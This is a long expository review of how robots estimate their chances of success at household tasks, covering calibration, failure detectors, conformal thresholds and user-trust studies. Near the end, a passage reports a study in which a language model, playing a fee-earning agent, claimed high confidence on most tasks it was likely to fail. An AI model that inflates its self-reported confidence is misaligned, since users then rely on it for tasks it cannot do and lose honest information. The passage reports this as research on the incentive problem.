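Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of 500 simulated attempts. It then makes 20 further attempts, each once in simulation and once in reality, and succeeds 16 times in simulation and 12 times in reality. Its real success rate in these attempts is 20 percentage points lower than its simulated rate, so the corrected estimate is 60%.

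The simulations improve the estimate only if their errors are consistent enough. If the simulator's only mistakes in the 20 pairs are 4 false successes, the differences between simulated and real results have a variance of 0.16. The real results alone have a variance of 0.24, so the simulations make the estimate more precise. If the simulator produces 6 false successes and 2 false failures, the correction is still −20 points, but the variance of the differences rises to 0.36. The owner would then do better to ignore the simulations and use the 12 real successes in 20 attempts.

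In experiments with 60 paired trials, the method needed 20% to 25% fewer real trials to reach the same precision. It did not reduce the number needed when the correlation was −0.05. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same kind of correction to delicate manipulation tasks.

The method corrects an average over a range of situations, and its statistical guarantee holds only if the real trials are a random sample of that range. An owner who made 20 real attempts with the vase would already have a track record for it. A manufacturer could instead measure the correction on cups and bottles and apply it to vases, but this assumes the simulator's error is the same for all three.

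### How long the owner would wait

Jeon and Ye generated 4,186 attempts, each 30 seconds long, in 100 hours of computing on NVIDIA H100 chips, or about 86 seconds per attempt, including the time to run the policy. At this speed, 20 attempts would take almost half an hour on one chip, or about a minute and a half on 20 chips. An owner might accept that wait for an heirloom vase, but for a can of soup it would be quicker to let the robot try.

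## Whether estimates hold up on tasks the robot has not tried

A manufacturer that corrects its simulator on cups and bottles has to assume that the same correction works for vases. Learned estimates of success depend on a similar assumption, because the estimate for a new task is based entirely on attempts at other tasks.

### Calibration belongs to a set of tasks

Whether a robot is calibrated depends on the mix of attempts used to check it, and a different mix can give a different answer.

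Suppose a robot reports a 90% chance of success before shelving cups and before folding towels, but succeeds with 90% of the cups and only 60% of the towels. Its developers test it on equal numbers of each, find that it succeeds 75% of the time, and correct its estimate from 90% to 75%. The robot is now perfectly calibrated on the test set, but its estimate is 15 points too low for cups and 15 points too high for towels. If an owner asks for three towels per cup, it will succeed only 67.5% of the time. If its uncorrected estimate for vases is also 90%, it will still tell the owner 75%, even if it drops most of them.

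Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to fit a model and the data it is later used on. The owner with many towels has changed only the mix of tasks, and the developers could allow for that by giving towels more weight in their records. The vases are a harder case, because the records don't show how often the robot succeeds with a vase when it gives a score of 90%.

Platt scaling and similar corrections assume that the calibration data resemble the data in use. VLAConf met this condition only because its developers refitted the correction for each altered set of tasks.

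### One failure detector for many tasks

An estimator might be more accurate on new tasks if it learned signs of failure that many tasks share. For example, a gripper that has missed a vase looks much like one that has missed a bottle. *SAFE* tests this idea by training a single failure detector on many tasks and then trying it on tasks left out of training.

At each step, the detector takes the internal numbers from the VLA's last layer and outputs a failure score. It has only one or two layers, to reduce the risk that it memorizes the training tasks. The training labels record only whether each attempt failed, so nobody has to mark when it went wrong. One version scores each step separately and adds up the scores. The total can range from 0 to the number of steps, so a robot couldn't report it as a probability. The other version also uses information from earlier steps and outputs a number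 between 0 and 1.

The developers had some reason to expect signs of failure to be shared across tasks. They mapped the internal states of π0-FAST, a variant of π0 that outputs tokens, in two dimensions and found that failed attempts at different simulated tasks ended up in the same region. In one attempt, the policy's state entered this region when the robot dropped a pot. But π0-FAST mostly failed in this simulator by making unstable movements that left the arm in odd positions, and such failures may look alike whatever the task. On a real arm with more varied tasks, the map did not clearly separate failures from successes.

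The table shows the AUROC of the version that adds up its scores. "Seen" means new attempts at the training tasks.

| Policy and setting | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.727 | 0.735 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.735 | 0.733 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.901 | 0.804 |
| π0, SimplerEnv (another simulator) | 0.895 | 0.848 |
| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.868 | 0.642 |

In simulation, the detector lost little or nothing on unseen tasks in three of the four tests. On the real arm, the result most relevant to an owner, its AUROC fell from 0.868 to 0.642, which was still better than any other method in the comparison. The developers suggest that the 13 real tasks were too diverse for their failures to have much in common.

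All of these figures use scores from well into the attempt. In LIBERO, the developers cut off scoring at the length of the shortest attempt at each task. They needed this cutoff because the simulator ends an attempt when the robot succeeds, but failed attempts run to the time limit, so a detector that only counted steps would otherwise have had a perfect AUROC.

### Conformal prediction

A failure score is of little use without a threshold for triggering an alarm. SAFE sets this threshold by conformal prediction, a method that uses past scores to limit how often a new score will exceed the threshold.

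Suppose a robot has succeeded in nine attempts, and these were the highest failure scores it reached in each, in ascending order:

0.10, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.25, 0.31, 0.38, 0.46, 0.60

The owner will accept a false alarm in at most 20% of successful attempts. Researchers call this limit α. With n past scores, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up if necessary:

(9 + 1) × (1 − 0.2) = 8

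The eighth score is 0.46, so the robot raises an alarm whenever its score goes above that. If it makes a tenth successful attempt under the same conditions, the highest score in that attempt is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It exceeds 0.46 only if it comes ninth or tenth, so the chance of a false alarm is 2 in 10.

This argument works even if the scores predict failure poorly. It requires only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the ten scores is equally likely.

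SAFE uses a threshold that changes over time, because a score that is normal while the robot is placing an object may be worrying while it is still reaching. The method averages the scores of successful attempts at each moment. It then finds each attempt's largest excess over this average, scaled by how much scores usually vary at that moment. These largest excesses replace the nine scores in the example.

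The guarantee limits how many successful attempts trigger an alarm, but it doesn't establish how many failures the detector will catch or how likely an attempt is to fail after an alarm. Suppose the detector flags 20% of successes and 60% of failures. If the robot fails in 10 of 100 attempts, there will be 18 false alarms and 6 correct ones, so only a quarter of alarms will be correct. If it fails in 50, there will be 10 false alarms and 30 correct ones, so three-quarters will be correct. To interpret an alarm, the owner needs to know how often the robot fails at the task, which nobody knows when the task is new.

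A novel task can also break exchangeability. Suppose the robot can shelve a vase, but the unfamiliar scene raises all its failure scores by 0.2. Four of the nine scores in the example would then exceed 0.46, for a false-alarm rate of about 44% instead of 20%. *SAFE* reports this kind of problem with thresholds that were set on seen tasks and applied to unseen ones. The false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen limit in two of the five tests and exceeded it in three.

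Recording more attempts at the same tasks would not restore the guarantee. The ranking argument would work again if the developers' tasks and the owner's task were all drawn at random from one pool, but it would then have to rank tasks, using one attempt from each. Seven calibration tasks would give only seven scores, however many times the robot tried each one, and the lowest false-alarm rate the argument could then guarantee is 1 in 8.

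### Training each estimate on the next one

An alarm is less informative than a probability. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues train a network to estimate the chance of success at every moment of an attempt. They evaluate it with the sequential Brier score, which is the ordinary Brier score calculated separately for each moment t:

Brier score at time t = average of (estimate at time t − final outcome)²

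To find the estimate with the best score, consider all the attempts that have looked the same up to now, and suppose that a share p of them will succeed. If the robot states a probability q in this situation, its expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The robot can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when q equals p. The best estimate is therefore the true chance of success given everything that has happened so far.

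In reinforcement learning, where systems learn from rewards, a policy's value function is the total reward it can expect from the current situation onwards. If the only reward is 1 for completing the task, this expected reward equals the probability of success, p. Learning a calibrated success estimate is then the same problem as learning a value function, so researchers can use existing methods for it.

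The simplest method, called Monte Carlo, pushes every estimate in an attempt towards the final outcome. Temporal-difference learning pushes each estimate towards the next one, and only the last estimate towards the outcome:

loss = sum of (estimate now − estimate at the next step)² + (last estimate − outcome)²

Suppose the robot estimates its chance of success at 70%, then 60%, then 20%, and then drops the vase. Monte Carlo training pushes all three estimates towards 0. Temporal-difference training pushes the 70% towards 60%, the 60% towards 20%, and the 20% towards 0. The next-step estimates it uses as targets come from an older copy of the network, which the researchers update only periodically to keep training stable.

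Temporal-difference training lets attempts share evidence. Suppose the robot has held the vase firmly in 20 attempts, and 18 of them succeeded. One of the two failures was the only attempt that began with the vase on its side. From this one attempt, a robot trained with the Monte Carlo method would learn to predict failure when the vase is on its side. A robot trained with the temporal-difference method would learn that this start led to a firm grasp, after which it usually succeeds, and would estimate a chance of success close to 90%. That could be too high if a vase picked up from its side is also harder to put down.

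Both methods require recorded outcomes. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues use a two-step example to show that the policy's own action probabilities can't replace those records. An attempt succeeds if its total reward is 1. In the first step, action B earns a reward of 1 and action A earns nothing. Neither action earns anything in the second step. An optimal policy always chooses B first and may then choose at random, so its action probabilities are 100% and 50%. It always succeeds, even though the 50% makes it look unsure. A policy that always chose A first and then chose at random would have the same probabilities but would never succeed.

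### Comparison with a constant estimate

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues tested their method on LIBERO-10 and on recorded attempts by two real arms, a WidowX and a Franka. In LIBERO-10, they trained on seven tasks, tested on the other three, and averaged the results over 21 random runs with different splits.

The table shows Brier scores on unseen tasks. The second column is for a robot that always states its average success rate, calculated here from the published success rates over all tasks. A constant based only on the seen tasks would usually do slightly worse. In the next two columns, the same network takes the policy's internal numbers as input and is trained either on final outcomes, as in SAFE, or by temporal differences. The last column also uses temporal differences, but with action probabilities as input.

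| Policy and setting | Constant | Internal numbers, final outcomes | Internal numbers, temporal differences | Action probabilities, temporal differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.250 | 0.255 | 0.218 | 0.197 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.240 | 0.148 | 0.163 | 0.141 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.146 | 0.172 | 0.097 | – |
| UniVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.085 | 0.162 | 0.100 | 0.107 |
| OpenVLA, WidowX | 0.248 | 0.213 | 0.153 | 0.192 |
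| π0-FAST, Franka | 0.250 | 0.288 | 0.215 | 0.228 |

The network did worse than the constant in four of the six tests when it was trained on final outcomes, but beat it in five when trained with temporal differences. The exception was UniVLA, which succeeds in about 91% of attempts, so a constant is hard to beat. The training may also have hurt the estimates for UniVLA, because the researchers gave extra weight to whichever outcome was rarer. For UniVLA that was failure, so the weighting would make the estimates too pessimistic.

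Better Brier scores did not always come with better discrimination. For OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, temporal-difference training on the internal numbers improved the Brier score but lowered the AUROC on unseen tasks from 0.690 to 0.651. For π0, the same training raised the AUROC from 0.650 to 0.829.

The scores in the table seem to come from late in each attempt, because the researchers' related comparisons use the length of the shortest attempt at each task. The researchers also tracked the Brier scores throughout the attempts and compared them with those of a constant estimate equal to the average success rate on the seen tasks. Early on, the temporal-difference estimates were about as good as the ones trained on final outcomes. As the attempts progressed, most of the temporal-difference estimates improved steadily on the constant, while several of the others hardly improved on it. The researchers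 don't specify when the advantage begins or claim that it exists before the first movement.

The estimates also failed to carry over to a different robot. When the researchers applied the OpenVLA estimator trained in LIBERO-10 to the WidowX arm, its AUROC was 0.537 and its Brier score was 0.413, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering "50%" every time. An estimator of the same type trained on other tasks with the WidowX arm had a Brier score of 0.192.

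### Practising on altered scenes

Developers can try to collect calibration data under the conditions they expect the robot to face. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added deliberately altered attempts to SAFE's data. In LIBERO, they placed extra objects in the scene and had a language model reword the instructions without changing the task. On a real arm, they also changed backgrounds and introduced new objects. They ran the policy again in each altered situation because the robot might move differently there. They used these attempts to train the detector and to set its thresholds.

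They tested the detectors in LIBERO-Plus, a version of the simulator with a wider range of changes, and on the real arm with clutter, different lighting, new objects and new tasks. The table shows their two measures, averaged over 30 random runs. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures that trigger an alarm. Here it is also averaged over nine values of α.

| Test | "ROC-AUC", SAFE | "ROC-AUC", SAFECAST | F1, SAFE | F1, SAFECAST | F1, always predicting failure |
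|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated π0 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Simulated OpenVLA | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Real π0 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Real π0-FAST | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

A detector that scores below 0.5 here can still be better than chance, because Rajaprakash and colleagues compute ROC-AUC over only the part of the curve that their values of α reach. They record the false-alarm rate and the share of failures caught at each value, then take the area under the curve through those points. The usual AUROC covers every possible threshold, from no alarms to an alarm on every attempt. A detector that always predicts failure scores 0 on their measure and 0.5 on the usual one. If a detector's false-alarm rate runs from 10% to 50% across the values of α and it catches 80% of failures at every one, it scores 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, although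 its usual AUROC would be about 0.81.

A detector can therefore score higher on this measure without getting better at telling failures from successes. When the researchers used the altered attempts only to set the thresholds and left the detector unchanged, the score for simulated π0 rose from 0.33 to 0.44. Most of that gain probably came from thresholds that covered more of the curve.

SAFECAST had a higher F1 than SAFE in all four tests, but for π0 on the real arm both scored lower than a detector that always predicts failure. That detector is useless to an owner, but it gets a high F1 because this policy failed in more than half its attempts. The real-robot tests also used little data. For π0, the researchers had 76 attempts for training the detector and 72 for setting its thresholds, including the altered ones.

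Simulation can make up for some of this shortage. A detector trained on simulated attempts, with thresholds set on real altered attempts, had an F1 of 0.52 on the real arm, compared with 0.48 for a detector that used only real attempts for both training and setting thresholds.

The detector generally did worse when Rajaprakash and colleagues pooled further kinds of changes, including lighting and table textures, than when they used only extra objects and reworded instructions. They also note that performance may still drop when the robot meets a change unlike those in its data, and that their method doesn't restore the conformal guarantee. Moving a marker near a cup during training may prepare a detector for a cluttered shelf, but whether it prepares the detector for a vase is much less clear.

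### How much a robot can know before it moves

Detectors have trouble with unseen tasks even halfway through an attempt. *FIERCE* (Tan, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared six detectors on held-out tasks in the simulated benchmark VLABench. Their AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.82 when they used whole attempts, and from 0.58 to 0.69 when they used only the first half. The paper's own detector was the best in both cases. SAFE scored 0.73 on whole attempts and 0.58 on first halves, although a later rerun did not reproduce its scores.

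The best evidence for a warning at the start comes from *SAFE*. After the first time step, its detector had flagged 40% of π0-FAST's failures in LIBERO-10. The score at that step depends on the internal state the policy uses to choose its first movements, so a robot could compute it before moving. But this result is for one policy in one simulator, and it is one of the cases in which false alarms exceeded their limit. In an example from Francis-Meretzki and colleagues, a detector predicted failure from the first frame of an attempt to put a blue cup on a plate, but the real arm succeeded.

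Before the robot moved, VLAConf's estimates were hardly better than the average success rate, even on familiar tasks. So for a new task, the average over other tasks is a reasonable starting point, but it can be far off. SAFE reports π0's success rates on eight SimplerEnv tasks, four for each of two simulated robots, with 100 attempts per task. The rates ranged from 40% to 88%, and predicting each one from the average of the same robot's other three tasks would have missed by about 25 percentage points.

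A few attempts at the new task would improve on this quickly. Judging by how much the eight rates vary, the average from other tasks deserves about as much weight as five real attempts at the new one:

estimate = (5 × average + successes) / (5 + attempts)

If the average is 63% and the robot then shelves the vase in 2 of 10 attempts, the estimate drops to 34%. The next table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error of this estimate, assuming that success rates on new tasks vary as much as they did across those eight tasks.

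| Attempts at the new task | Typical error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 5 | 14 |
| 15 | 10 |
| 25 | 8 |
| 70 | 5 |

After about 70 attempts, the estimate would be off by more than 10 points about 1 time in 20. Household tasks may vary more than these eight, especially since the developers left out a task the policy almost always succeeded at. The estimate before any attempts would then be worse, but 70 attempts would still be enough.

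These numbers apply to a single success rate for the whole task. An estimate that changes with the situation needs a separate check for each level of confidence. Suppose the robot reports 90% when the vase stands in the open and 50% when it is behind a lamp. To confirm both figures to within 10 points, someone would have to record about 35 attempts in the open and 96 behind the lamp. They might have to repeat the test after every software update. The test would also produce a track record for both positions, which the owner could use without the estimate.

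## Whether users prefer the estimate or the record

A manufacturer could show owners both a robot's estimate and its track record and let them decide which to use. Sheidlower and colleagues studied how people interpret such information, first in an online study and then in a small one beside a working robot. They recruited 112 people online and excluded 11. Among the 101 who remained, 36 had no experience with robots and 38 had only slight experience.

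Each participant assessed a robot on 16 tasks, most of them kitchen chores such as closing an oven door or moving a can of soup to the refrigerator. For each one, they first saw a description, a picture of the scene and information about the robot's performance. They then rated statements such as "I trust the robot to do the task on its own" on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Finally, they watched a video of a real robot attempting the task and answered more questions, including whether they would let it try again.

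The box could contain four kinds of information. The last column of the table shows how many participants agreed, at the end of the study, that each kind was useful for deciding whether they wanted to use the robot.

| Information | Example, for putting a can of Coke in a basket | Found it useful |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated success rate | The robot estimates that it will succeed 3 times in 5 | 79% |
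| Estimated failure | It estimates that it may drop the can and miss the basket | 63% |
| Related-task success rate | It has put an eggplant in a pot 7 times in 10 | 84% |
| Related-task failure | It has missed the eggplant and hit the sink | 71% |

The researchers used all 16 combinations of the four kinds of information, from a box with none of them to a box with all four, so that they could compare answers given with and without each kind.

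The researchers had predicted that participants would find all four kinds of information useful and would rate the estimated success rate highest. Participants did find all four useful, but the related-task success rate scored five points higher than the estimate, a difference of only about five people. Participants more clearly preferred success rates to descriptions of failure, both for estimates and for real data.

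### Reasons for preferring one or the other

Participants also explained in their own words how they had used the information, and two researchers labelled the answers by theme. Participants stated a preference for real data in 31 answers and for estimates in 30. At least 40 of the 101 participants therefore stated neither, and many said they relied on both.

Participants who preferred real data tended to talk about where the number came from, and one called the data "tangible evidence" of reliability. Those who preferred estimates liked that the estimates were about the requested task. Among those who mentioned trust, 18 said they trusted the estimates and 11 were sceptical of them. The sceptics usually preferred real data.

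Twenty participants described an order in which they used the information. For example, one used the estimate to gauge the robot's reliability and used the robot's past performance to decide whether to trust it. Five of the 20 mentioned thresholds. One of them felt uneasy about any estimate below 70% and turned to the related task's success rate when the box contained no estimate.

For 19 participants, the value of a record depended on how similar the recorded task was to the new one. One said they would disregard the record of a dissimilar task and go with their gut. Earlier experiments found the same pattern in people's trust. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) had 32 people watch a robot succeed or fail at two household tasks, then rate their trust in it to repeat those tasks and to do others, on a seven-point scale. The two ratings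 differed by an average of 0.28 points when the other task was of the same kind, such as picking up a different object, and by 1.78 points when it was of a different kind, such as finding its way around a room after picking up objects.

Some trust carried over even between categories. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) found a similar effect with software in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. People who thought an AI was more accurate at one task also expected more of it at the next.

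Giving less weight to a dissimilar task is sensible, but the owner still needs to know which tasks are similar for the robot. The human coders in Sheidlower and colleagues' study chose related tasks whose success rates were a worse guide than the average over all tasks. A participant who considered two tasks similar could therefore have followed this rule and still reached the wrong conclusion.

### Beside a working robot

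People might judge what they need to know about a robot differently when they watch it on video than when they stand next to it. For the second study, Sheidlower and colleagues set up a robot arm in the lobby of a university building, where it repeatedly tried to put cans of soup on a shelf. They had trained it on this one task, so its policy was not a robot foundation model. The arm usually succeeded, but sometimes missed the can, pushed it into the shelf or dropped it on the table.

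Fourteen people watched the robot and read an example of each kind of information for its task. They rated how useful each kind would be, but did not have to predict the outcome of any attempts. A large majority again found all four useful, and the ratings did not differ significantly. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The 16-point gap between estimated success rates and estimated failures in the online study would equal about two people here.

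Their comments about failure were more personal than those made online. One person pictured the robot dropping a can on the ceramic tiles at home, and another asked whether a failure would damage anything or hurt anyone. Three said they would want a robot to be roughly as capable as a human before they used it.

### What people want to know about failure

When the researchers asked the online participants what else they wanted to know, 38 people asked for more of the same kinds of information, which was the most common answer. The next most common was the robot's capabilities, such as its strength, dexterity and sensors. Eight people asked about speed. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) presents a dataset of people's questions for household robots, many of which are also about what a robot can do and how it would handle difficulties.

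Failure came up often too. Sheidlower and colleagues labelled 23 answers as asking about failure rates or what a failure might affect, 7 as asking how bad a failure could be, and 5 as asking whether the robot could recover. Despite this interest, failure descriptions may have been rated lower because they lacked the information people wanted. None of them included how often the failure happened or how much damage it could do. In about half, the robot failed to take hold of the object. An owner learns little from reading that the robot may leave an orange in its bowl, because they would already expect a failure to look like that.

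High success rates made participants more comfortable with letting the robot work in their home, but descriptions of its failures did not. The descriptions can still be useful, since an owner should become less comfortable after hearing about a dangerous failure.

A more detailed experiment suggests that people react differently to different failures. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 326 people watched videos of a robot arm trying to put a plastic water bottle in the trash. Before each video, they bet $2 of their payment on either the robot or a coin toss. The researchers combined each choice with the person's stated confidence in it to get a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot). The table shows how the average score changed after people watched one failure.

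| What the robot did | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without grasping it | −3.40 |
| Froze before grasping the bottle | −2.46 |
| Put a marker in a mug | −1.68 |
| Put a stapler in the trash | −0.67 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the trash | +0.19 |

The evidence that these five failures differ in their effect is weak (p = 0.034, or 0.068 after correction for multiple tests). The thermos result also has a simple explanation, since 42% of the people who saw that video thought the robot had succeeded. The order of the failures is still interesting because it doesn't match the harm they would do. Most owners would rather have a robot that leaves a bottle on the table than one that throws away their thermos. Violette and colleagues suggest that people may give a robot partial credit for putting the wrong object in the right place.

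A description of how a robot fails could be misleading by itself. In Sheidlower and colleagues' study, the robot that had to put a bottle of tea in the refrigerator door was described as sometimes reaching for the wrong object. If people find such mistakes relatively harmless, the description may reassure them even though the robot succeeded only once in five attempts, so an owner needs to see the success rate next to it.

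People also forgave failures quickly. After two more videos in which the robot succeeded, people who had first watched an unrecovered failure averaged a score of 3.88, compared with 4.58 for everyone else. But two successes in three attempts are compatible with a long-run success rate anywhere from 9% to 99%, so a score as high as 3.88 shows a lot of confidence for such a short record.

Severity is a separate quantity that a robot could try to estimate. *Failing Gracefully* (2026) describes a robot that assumes it will sometimes fail and plans its movements to limit the damage. For each nearby object or person, it considers how likely a failure is to affect them and how serious the result would be, so spilling hot coffee counts for more than spilling iced water. The framework leaves out the chance of failure itself, but an owner could combine all three:

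expected harm = chance of failure × chance of damage if it fails × severity of the damage

Suppose two robots each have an 80% chance of shelving a can. When the first fails, it nearly always leaves the can on the table, and only 5% of its failures cause damage. The second drops the can on the tiles, and half of its failures cause damage. The first therefore has a 1% chance of causing damage and the second has a 10% chance, although their success estimates are the same.

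### Whether the information improved predictions

People can value information that doesn't improve their predictions. Sheidlower and colleagues inferred participants' predictions from their ratings of a statement that they were confident of the robot's success, rather than asking directly whether each attempt would succeed. They counted "agree" and "strongly agree" as predictions of success, and every other rating as a prediction of failure. Of the four kinds of information, only the estimated success rate significantly improved accuracy, and participants who saw it were right 61.9% of the time.

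It is hard to judge that figure without knowing how well simpler methods would have done. The paper's appendix lists each task's success rate p, which makes it possible to work this out, assuming that the videos succeeded at the listed rates. Someone who always predicted success would have been right as often as the robots succeeded:

average of p over the 16 tasks = 66%

Someone who knew the rates and always predicted the likelier outcome would have done better, because they would have predicted failure for the four tasks with rates below 50%:

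average of the larger of p and 1 − p = 76%

The best anyone could expect from the rates alone is 76%, because a robot with an 80% success rate still fails one time in five. The table compares these calculated figures with the participants' result and two other rules.

| Way of predicting | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Predict success if the related task's rate is above 50% | 49% |
| Participants who saw the estimate | 61.9% |
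| Always predict success | 66% |
| Predict success if the estimate is at least 80% | 67% |
| Predict success if the estimate is above 50% | 76% |

Participants who saw the estimate therefore did slightly worse than someone who always predicted success, but accuracy was still higher with the estimate than without it. Participants may have understood the estimates better than their score suggests.

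One reason is that the researchers counted "neutral" answers as predictions of failure, although participants who chose "neutral" made no prediction. If those attempts succeeded as often as the rest, counting them this way would be wrong about two times in three. In that case, if one answer in eight was neutral, counting them all as predictions of success would raise accuracy by about 4 points, enough to close the gap with always predicting success. The increase would be smaller if participants were mostly neutral about the harder tasks.

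The wording of the statement also matters, because someone who sees an estimate of 70% may expect the robot to succeed without feeling confident that it will. A participant who agreed only when the estimate was at least 80% would have scored 67%, even if they understood every number perfectly. Asking directly which outcome was more likely would have avoided this problem.

In these pairs of tasks, the related task's success rate predicted the outcome of the requested task no better than a coin toss, so it is unsurprising that showing it didn't improve accuracy. Yet participants gave it the highest usefulness rating and were more comfortable with a robot when the rate was high. Their reaction was sensible, and it might have helped them if the tasks had been better matched.

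Some of the estimate's advantage may also have come from participants having just looked it up. Before rating their confidence in each task, they had to state the success rate the robot had estimated or say that it wasn't available. The researchers asked this to check that participants had read the box, but they asked no such question about the related task's record or either description of failure.

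Sheidlower and colleagues suggest that participants may have been overconfident. When people expressed the highest level of confidence, the displayed estimate averaged only about 76%. But the tasks left little room for a higher average, because only one had a success rate above 80%. If a participant chose "strongly agree" for exactly the 11 tasks with a rate of at least 70%, the average would be 80%. A five-point scale also doesn't measure what probability someone has in mind, so "strongly agree" could mean 76% to one person and 95% to another.

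### Why the study can't separate source from relevance

The estimates in this study were the robots' real success rates on the requested tasks, and the estimated failures were also real, so every estimate was necessarily accurate. This was a reasonable way to study how people use a good estimate, but the estimates that robots can compute before they move are much less reliable, especially for new tasks.

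The accuracy result is therefore closer to a best case. If the robots had overestimated every success rate by 35 percentage points, capped at 100%, all 16 tasks would have appeared more likely to succeed than to fail, and a participant who followed the estimates would have been right 66% of the time instead of 76%. By contrast, in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), the robot computed its reported confidence from 100 simulations of each task.

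The estimates were also worded like track records. A participant would read that the robot estimated it could complete the task "3/5 times, or 60% of the time", which is how someone would report five real attempts. A learned estimator would output only the 60%. People may have trusted the estimate more because it resembled a count.

A further difficulty concerns the comparison between estimates and records. Each estimate was about the requested task, while each record was about a different one. The study covered two of the four possible combinations:

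| | Requested task | Related task |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's estimate | Tested | Not tested |
| Real attempts | Not tested | Tested |

If people rated the two about equally, they may not care whether a number comes from an estimate or from real attempts. But they may also care a great deal about real attempts and equally about relevance, so that the two preferences cancel out. In the simplest model, each preference adds a fixed number of percentage points to the usefulness rating:

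benefit of real data − benefit of being about the requested task = 84 − 79 = 5

The ratings fit equally well whether real data adds 5 points and relevance adds none, or real data adds 30 and relevance adds 25. The accuracy results have the same problem, since the estimate could have helped because it was about the right task, regardless of its source.

Some participants asked for real data on the requested task, which they had not been given. Thirteen wanted the robot's actual success rate or failures on that task, and eight wanted to watch it try the task repeatedly. For a novel task, this information doesn't exist until the robot has tried it.

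### An experiment that would separate them

To learn whether the source of the number matters, researchers would have to change only the stated source. Half the participants would read that the robot estimates an 80% chance of putting the vase on the shelf, and the other half would read that it has done so in 80% of its attempts. Everyone would see the same picture, request and video, so any difference in the average response beyond chance would be due to the stated source.

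The researchers could avoid deceiving anyone by choosing tasks for which a robot's computed estimate matched its record. Two more groups could read the same statements about a related task, which would fill in the table and measure the effect of relevance. Varying the percentage would show how much people discount an estimate compared with a record. For example, they might be as willing to accept a robot with a recorded success rate of 70% as one that estimates its chance of success at 80%. Bets like those in Violette and colleagues' experiment would give participants a reason to take the number seriously.

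One reason the source might matter to an owner is that whoever produces an estimate may benefit from inflating it. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) analyse an AI agent that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task, whether or not it succeeds. They prove that completely honest reporting is not an equilibrium in a two-round version of this game. If users believed every report was honest, an agent with a hard task could claim high confidence and collect the fee, and the user would blame a failure on bad luck.

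Arghal and colleagues then gave a language model the agent's role and told it how likely it actually was to succeed at each task. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it was likely to fail. A home robot may not have an incentive to overstate its chances, but a manufacturer that charges for each task would. An owner could therefore reasonably trust a recorded success rate of 80% more than an estimate of 80%, at least if outsiders can check the record.

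No published study appears to have run this experiment with robots. The closest design is in *Label Over Logic?* (2026), which varied the stated authorship of written comments. People gave lower trust ratings when comments were labeled as written by an AI than when they were labeled as written by a human and an AI together. Only about 82% of participants correctly identified the source they had been shown, so a robot study would also need to check that participants can identify the source. It would need to ask about the source and the number equally, to avoid drawing attention to one of them.

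Such a study would also need more people than Sheidlower and colleagues had if the effect is small. With separate groups, it would need about 940 people per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one between 79% and 84%. Detecting a difference between 60% and 80% would take only about 80 per group.

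## Whether a reported estimate improves people's decisions to rely on a robot

Participants in Sheidlower and colleagues' study rated robots but never had to choose between letting a robot act and doing the job themselves. In other experiments, people made this kind of choice after reading or hearing a robot's self-assessment, and they lost points or time if they chose badly.

### Higher trust and more accurate trust

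An owner can make the mistake of relying on a robot for a task it can't do, which researchers call misuse, or of avoiding it for a task it can do, which they call disuse.

| | The robot can do the task | The robot can't do the task |
|---|---|---|
| The owner relies on it | The vase reaches the shelf | Misuse: the vase breaks |
| The owner doesn't rely on it | Disuse: the owner does unnecessary work | The owner shelves the vase safely |

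If a report only makes people trust the robot more, they will rely on it more in both columns, which reduces disuse but increases misuse. A useful report makes them rely on it more in the left column and less in the right.

Suppose an owner makes 100 requests, the robot can do 70 of them, and a breakage is four times as bad as a success is good. If the owner allows 70 requests at random, the robot will succeed at about 49 and break something in the other 21, for a score of 49 − 4 × 21 = −35. If the owner trusts the robot completely and allows all 100, the score falls to 70 − 4 × 30 = −50. If a good report helps the owner choose which 70 to allow, and the robot can do 65 of them, the score is 65 − 4 × 5 = 45. The owner who chose at random and the owner who chose well relied on the robot equally often, and they might give the same answers on a trust questionnaire.

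Greater trust would help only people who trust the robot too little, such as someone who never uses a very capable one. An experiment therefore has to measure whether people relied on the robot at the right times. Even an accurate self-assessment may fail to help. Norton and colleagues treat the robot's assessment, its communication and the person's understanding of it as separate stages, each with its own measures.

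### Taking the controls from a robot

*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* describes an online experiment in which 155 people guided a simulated robot across a grid to a goal. They could switch between steering the robot and letting it drive itself at any time, and they could also abort the mission. Falling into a crater ended the mission. Debris knocked the robot off course, but only when it was driving itself. The map showed only the areas the robot had explored or could currently sense, so participants couldn't see every hazard ahead.

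Every participant did some missions with a report of the robot's confidence and some without. The report was a sentence above the map, such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal", and used a five-level scale from "very bad" to "very good". Some participants got informed reports, which came from FaMSeC's outcome assessment. For the others, the computer picked a level at random. The researchers also had some robots follow their plan and others follow it only half the time and otherwise move at random.

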